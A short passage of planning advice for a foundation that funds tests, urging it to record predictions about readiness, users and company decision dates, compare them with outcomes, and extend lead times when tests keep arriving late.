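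After each decision, the foundation should compare what happened with what it expected, and move money back to building if there is time before the next decision. To make that comparison, it needs to write down its predictions, including when the test will be ready, who will use it and when the company will decide. If tests keep arriving six months late, the foundation should add six months to the lead time of its next project, even if the engineers are sure it will be on time.
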